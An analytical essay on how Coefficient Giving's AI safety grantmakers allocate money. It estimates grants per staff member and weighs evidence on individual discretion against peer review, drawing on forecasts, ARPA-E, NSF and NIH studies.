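The technical team had only three grantmakers in late 2025. Mendel wrote that its headcount had tripled in a year, which suggests it had about one in late 2024. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a rough count of everyone who works on AI at Coefficient Giving, including people who do not investigate grants.

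| Group | Year | Money | People | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | 2024 | $40 million | about 1 grantmaker | about $40 million |
| Technical AI safety team | 2025 | about $140 million | 3 grantmakers | about $47 million |
| All AI staff | 2026 | about $1 billion expected | about 70, in all roles | about $14 million |

The technical team seems to have increased its grantmaking in 2025 mainly by adding people, since the money per grantmaker rose by only about a sixth. That 2025 per-person estimate is somewhat too low if some of the three arrived partway through the year. Coefficient Giving has not published comparable staff numbers for the governance team, which directed over $140 million in 2025.

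Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (2026), the job advertisement that gives the average of more than $10 million per grantmaker, also says that many grantmakers move more than $50 million in their first year. The average covers all the AI and biosecurity teams. If it refers to 2025, when those teams committed $416 million in total, they had at most about 40 grantmakers.

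The number of technical grants is also unpublished, but the bulletin lists 226 public AI grants in 2025, worth about $400 million in total, or an average of about $1.8 million each. If the technical team's grants were of average size, the team made about 79 that year, or 26 per grantmaker. A grantmaker who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks has about 70 hours per grant, including time for meetings, existing grantees and every rejected proposal.

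Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. If his colleagues do the same, each grant gets fewer than 35 hours of other work, although some of the time spent steering applicants also helps to evaluate them. Still, Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda alone in 2016. A grantmaker in 2025 could have spent that long on a few grants, but only by spending much less time on the rest.

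### What grantmakers can decide for themselves

Coefficient Giving told applicants for the technical jobs that it expected to rely significantly on grantmakers' "inside views" (their own understanding of a question) about individual grants and often whole research agendas. It also promised junior staff significant responsibility, especially in areas they know well. A senior program officer might manage a significant share of the team's budget.

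Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*, which describes another AI role, offers program officers significant autonomy over what to prioritise and how to carry it out.

According to these descriptions, grantmakers have a lot of power over which grants are considered, but there is no mention of whether they can approve grants alone. Their power over what is considered may matter more in practice, because a grantmaker who chooses the subject, finds the founder and helps shape the plan has made most of the decisions before an approver reads anything.

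Even new staff seem to have this kind of influence. Muehlhauser wrote that four people on his governance team joined during or soon after their studies, and that all of them directed a lot of funding and contributed to strategy within 18 months. One of the four, Catherine Brewer, later joined Muehlhauser in recommending a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. About two years into the job, Mendel and his colleague Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research.

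Coefficient Giving named two recommenders for each of these grants but did not say who approved them. If Brewer was the main investigator for the Epoch AI grant, Muehlhauser's sign-off might have been enough under the rule for typical grants, even though he had helped make the case for it. But the grant was much larger than usual, so more senior people may well have reviewed it.

### The case for spending less time on each grant

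Muehlhauser argued that when his organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving believes that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

Suppose a grantmaker makes 26 grants a year but could instead make 13 with twice the scrutiny. If each grant she gives up would have done half as much good as each one she keeps, the extra scrutiny would have to make the other 13 grants 50% better to compensate. The unspent money can still do some good later, so the required improvement is smaller than that. Even so, a second week of checking is unlikely to improve an ordinary $200,000 research grant by that much. The extra week could easily be worthwhile for a $50 million grant.

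An approver's extra questions also use up the time of the person best able to find the next grant.

According to Mendel, the technical team thought that its distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same while its headcount and grantmaking both roughly tripled. This is some evidence that the team grew without lowering its standards, and it would strongly support delegation if someone had measured it. But it is the team's opinion of its own work, and most of the 2025 grants could not have produced many results by the end of that year.

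One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that grantmaking could be faster still. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder. Its recruits investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, based largely on common sense. He named five established AI safety groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't use the same method if it works.

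Muehlhauser replied that good groups can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet its bar. He added that his staff did not have time to check every few months whether each grantee needed more. But he also knew things that made him less optimistic about some of the other fund's quick grants, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made them.

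### What scarce time can distort

Large grants to familiar people are the easiest way for a busy team to give away money. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, an established alignment researcher. That equals about 90 grants of average size, and investigating it surely took less time than investigating 90 grants to strangers. Its AI and biosecurity teams have made most of their grants over $20 million in 2026.

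Redwood and Epoch AI were already grantees, so staff already had their track records as evidence. Relying on that evidence is not favouritism, but it becomes a problem if unknown applicants lose out because nobody has time to learn about them. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that the technical team had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals.

Limited staff time has also closed one way for people unknown to the staff to seek funding. Muehlhauser's team ended its own open call so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. He would have preferred to do both, but he said that creating new grantees takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants. Anyone can answer an open call, whereas a recruiter tends to start with people she knows or has heard of, so the field of candidates can become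 narrower even if staff investigate each one as carefully as before.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) argued that a single program officer's uncertain judgement can virtually decide whether a grantee survives, because often no other funder could take over. He had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think. He wanted several large funders whose staff would judge independently and catch what the others missed. Lewars advises donors and runs his own fund, so he could benefit if donors took this advice.

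He also acknowledged that more funders would give a harmful project more chances to find a backer. If five independent funders each had a 10% chance of mistakenly supporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%. More funders also make it less likely that a good project is overlooked by all of them. If each of the five misses a good project half the time, all five miss it only about 3% of the time.

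Hiring more investigators would ease the load on current ones but could add to approvers' work. If one person approved all of the technical team's estimated 79 grants, that person would read a new write-up about every three working days. Three more investigators working at the same pace would double that load unless Coefficient Giving also added approvers. Similarly, Muehlhauser said his team could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced staff to manage them. Approvers clearly have more to read now, but no published evidence shows that they read less carefully.

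Hiring is also slow because Coefficient Giving is selective. When Mendel received his offer, he learned that he was the only candidate left. A year later the team wanted three or four more grantmakers and was not sure it would find them. It would lower its hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it much would do long-term harm. This caution makes sense for an organisation that trusts individuals, but it also keeps the team small and so increases the pressure to check each grant less. The critic who commented on Mendel's post had a list of about ten experts, many of whom did not want to leave their current work but would be interested in directing grants part-time. If Coefficient Giving used them, it would have to decide how far to trust people it had never employed.

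## What evidence there is on individual judgement in grantmaking

Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers have a lot of influence over large sums. Evidence on whether they use it better than a committee would could come from the organisation's own records and from public agencies that let individual officials choose research projects.

### Forecasts about grants

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organisation began making numerical forecasts about grants in early 2016. Investigators can include them in a write-up, for example by giving a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. If the approvers accept the grant, the forecasts go into a database. The investigator later marks each one true or false, usually while considering a renewal.

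By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 that staff had marked true or false, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
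- if it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who said 68% every time and was right 68% of the time would score about the same as Open Philanthropy. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting, scored 0.21, though on different questions.

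The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events to which staff gave a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. The main exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. The forecasts were weaker on resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 0.25. Good calibration alone doesn't help in choosing between events, because someone who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen.

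Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so the scores probably understate how well they could predict with more effort. The scores could also overstate their accuracy, because investigators chose what to forecast, usually marked their own answers, and had not yet scored 487 of the forecasts that were due. They also wrote the forecasts in a document meant to win approval, which gave them a reason to sound confident.

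Even excellent forecasts of this kind would not show that Open Philanthropy had chosen the right grants. An investigator might correctly predict that a group will hire four researchers and publish two papers, even if the papers make no AI system safer. The database also covers only approved grants, so it doesn't show what rejected applicants went on to do. Hits-based giving depends on judging whether a huge success has a 2% or a 10% chance, which is a different skill from predicting whether a grantee will hire on time.

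Staff still have a good reason to forecast milestones, because they can check those forecasts. Only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but found that many were too vague to judge.

GiveWell's forecasts are easier for outsiders to check because it publishes them with its grants. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Staff were slightly too confident about likely events and often too optimistic about timelines. Some forecasts are about outcomes close to the health benefit GiveWell wants, such as how many people use chlorinated water, but AI safety has no equivalent measure.

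### What check-ins can teach

Open Philanthropy originally expected to review every grant in depth and publish the results, but by 2018 it had settled for light check-ins (Davis, 2018, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). After talking to a grantee, staff note any "updates" (developments that raise or lower the good they expect from the grant), "impact" (major milestones that made the world better or worse) and "lessons" (things that change how they think about giving). Davis expected most grants to yield no lessons.

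A failed grant is weak evidence about a program officer's judgement when a hits-based funder expects most grants to fail. For example, a manager might think a new officer is equally likely to be a good one, whose grants succeed 10% of the time, or a weaker one, whose grants succeed 5% of the time. Ten failures in a row would raise the chance that the officer is the weaker one only from 50% to about 63%.

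Staff can learn more when they see why a grant failed. One grantee tried to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, but only 58 got work in 2016. Open Philanthropy learned that American farmers were less interested than it had assumed and that the visa process had more bureaucratic problems than it should have. It did not renew the grant, largely for these reasons.

Few AI safety grants are likely to fail in a way that teaches as much. Davis wrote that grantees in policy and in building new fields rarely succeed or fail clearly during a single grant. Even when a grant appears to succeed, it can be hard to credit the funder. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to campaigns that helped persuade more than 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Davis acknowledged that some early pledges, made before the funding, might have made much or all of this inevitable.

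Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a success rate for its AI grants. Coefficient Giving cites examples of hits and disappointments, but none is an AI safety grant. The hits are its funding of protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, and the disappointments come from malaria research, pandemic policy and science funding.

Outsiders have not supplied the missing evidence. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for a study comparing large funders that make risky bets with those that rely on strong evidence. He found a volunteer, but the project stalled in August 2017 because most large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest typically had none from before 2000.

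### Program directors at ARPA-E

The most useful comparison I know of comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Outside experts score every full proposal, but a program director decides which ones to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's records of those scores to compare the directors' choices with those the scores alone would have produced.

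The study covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. For a programme that funded nine projects, the top scorers were the nine proposals with the highest average scores. Of the 165 finished projects in the data, 55% were not top scorers in their programme. The figure would have been close to 69% if the directors had ignored the scores and chosen at random, so the directors agreed with the reviewers to some extent.

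Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer loved, even if another scored them low. This is roughly what Karnofsky hoped individual discretion would achieve. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", but Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words and reviewers rarely used this one, so I would not put much weight on that finding.

The low-scoring projects performed about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment. But the study covered only 165 projects, so it could have missed large differences. Projects with low average scores were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to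 lead to a patent application, so the reviewers' doubts seemed justified in that comparison.

Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what the rejected proposals with high scores would have achieved, and it was too early to see any transformative successes. Their results suggest that discretion did little obvious harm in the first few years, but don't show that it led to better research. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that features such as the directors' autonomy can help ARPA-E succeed but don't guarantee that it will.

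At both ARPA-E and Coefficient Giving, a specialist proposes grants and a senior person usually agrees. But ARPA-E's directors read several outside reviews before deciding whether to follow them, so the study tests only the judgement of people advised by a panel. Coefficient Giving's investigators also consult experts, but they usually choose whom to ask and don't have to collect scores. The 2016 review of MIRI was closer to ARPA-E's method.

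Program directors at ARPA-E also serve three-year terms, so they have less reason to build a record of safe choices, and their successors can correct their blind spots. Coefficient Giving has not announced fixed terms for its grantmakers.

### Small and fast grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once let its programme officers make small grants without outside review. They made 4,972 between 1990 and 2006, worth $284 million in total. For *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) surveyed more than 4,000 recipients, interviewed NSF staff and traced citations. They concluded that more than 10% of the grants had led to transformative results, compared with the 3% a National Academies report had suggested expecting.

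One grant helped researchers show that they could detect DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. At the time, nobody had proposed sequencing DNA this way in a refereed journal, and the work led to an active field of research.

The 10% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Wagner and Alexander had no control group and got much of their evidence from people who had received or made the grants. A small early grant can also get credit for a discovery that needed much larger grants later.

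They interpreted the high success rate as a sign that officers had been too cautious. A low rate might have suggested either boldness or bad judgement. Hits-based funders have the same problem, since almost any success rate can seem to support their approach unless they say in advance what rate would count against it.

NSF officers also used little of their freedom. A 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6% of the agency's budget on these grants, although they could have spent 5%. Wagner and Alexander suspected that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks.

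Two newer NSF schemes, RAPID and EAGER, also skip outside review. IFP's *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH* reports that they usually deliver money in less than a month, while typical federal science grants take 9 to 12 months to review. But Good Science Project, which studies science funding, found that the number of RAPID grants rose in 2020, then fell in 2021 to its lowest level since 2014. EAGER awards reached a record low the same year. NSF officials reportedly said programme officers were nervous about making grants without peer review.

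The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI safety funders too, but the success rate is harder to apply. NSF's grants averaged less than $60,000, so their success rate is a better guide to small seed grants than to the multimillion-dollar grants that Coefficient Giving now makes to established groups.

In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, a private scheme that funded research on COVID-19, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months (Marginal Revolution, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, 2021). Recipients have reason to speak well of a funder, and the survey didn't measure whether the scheme had chosen the best applicants. The responses do suggest that slow funding can stop good projects as well as delay them, which would also matter in AI safety, where research can become outdated quickly.

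### How reliable are panels?

Peer review, the main alternative to individual discretion, has not been properly tested either. A review quoted in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review".

Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). The reviewers disagreed about which applications were good, and an application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

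Discussion increased agreement within NIH review panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels reviewing the same applications was −0.05.

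These reviewers had the hard task of telling excellent proposals from good ones, because NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. A panel would probably agree more if some of the proposals were terrible.

A larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly count as good. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently disagreed with others. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in a subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

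Disagreement among reviewers is also a problem when one program officer decides, because if qualified people disagree this much, a grant may depend on which of them happens to work at Coefficient Giving. Combining more opinions reduces the role of luck. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated from earlier studies that funders would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. AI safety is a small field and could hardly supply that many for every grant, especially if funders excluded people who also want Coefficient Giving's money.

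Reviewers can agree reliably and still all be wrong. Goldstein and Kearney cite research by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers systematically mark down novel proposals. Adding more reviewers with that bias would make decisions more consistent but no fairer to new ideas. Their finding is the most direct support I have found for Karnofsky's claim that groups screen out unusual work, though it doesn't show that a single program officer would be less biased.

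Panels may be better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance could explain some of this gap. If two reviewers each picked a fifth of the applications at random, the second would reject 80% of those the first rejected but pick only 20% of those the first picked.

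Research on NIH grants also suggests that peer review scores do little to predict which of the strongest proposals will be most productive. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants found that those with better scores led to more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, it would have funded 58% of the projects that ended up in the more cited half, compared with 50% under a lottery.

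Both findings can be true, since reviewers may recognise serious flaws without being able to rank good proposals. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH could use reviewers to find the top 20% and then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. Choosing by priorities would give officials considerable discretion.

This gives an AI safety funder some reason to check small proposals for serious problems and then decide quickly. But citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, and a highly cited paper might mostly help companies build more powerful systems. Fang and colleagues also did not test whether an informed program officer could predict results better than the panels did.

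### When nobody else can correct the mistake

A scientist rejected by one public agency can often apply to another. If the second agency funds the project and it succeeds, everyone can see what the first one missed. In AI safety, a project that Coefficient Giving rejects may never happen, and then there is no evidence of whether rejecting it was a mistake.

Coefficient Giving's influence also makes success harder to interpret. If it funds one approach to AI safety generously for five years and gives another nothing, the first will almost certainly have more researchers and papers by the end. That would look like good judgement even if the second approach would have done better with the same money.

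NSF's small grants had a later check that was independent of the officer who made them. Regular NSF grants normally had to pass outside review, and two-thirds of the small-grant recipients in Wagner and Alexander's survey had used their results in an application for a regular grant or planned to. Of those known to have applied, 73% had won one. Coefficient Giving's renewals usually have no such outside check.

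Funders also need a record of what other judges would have chosen, and NIH may soon have less of one. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) describes a proposal to withhold review scores from both applicants and the officials who choose grants. An official could then pass over a top-scoring project for a much weaker one without anybody noticing, because both might be labelled "most competitive".

Coefficient Giving could create such a record by asking outside experts, who would have no vote, to score its AI proposals. It could then compare the grants that both its staff and the experts liked with those that only its staff liked. But if 10% of one group and 5% of the other turned out to be hits, it would need about 430 grants in each group to detect the difference reliably. At the technical team's estimated pace of 79 grants a year, making that many grants would take about 11 years, plus the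 time needed to recognise a hit.
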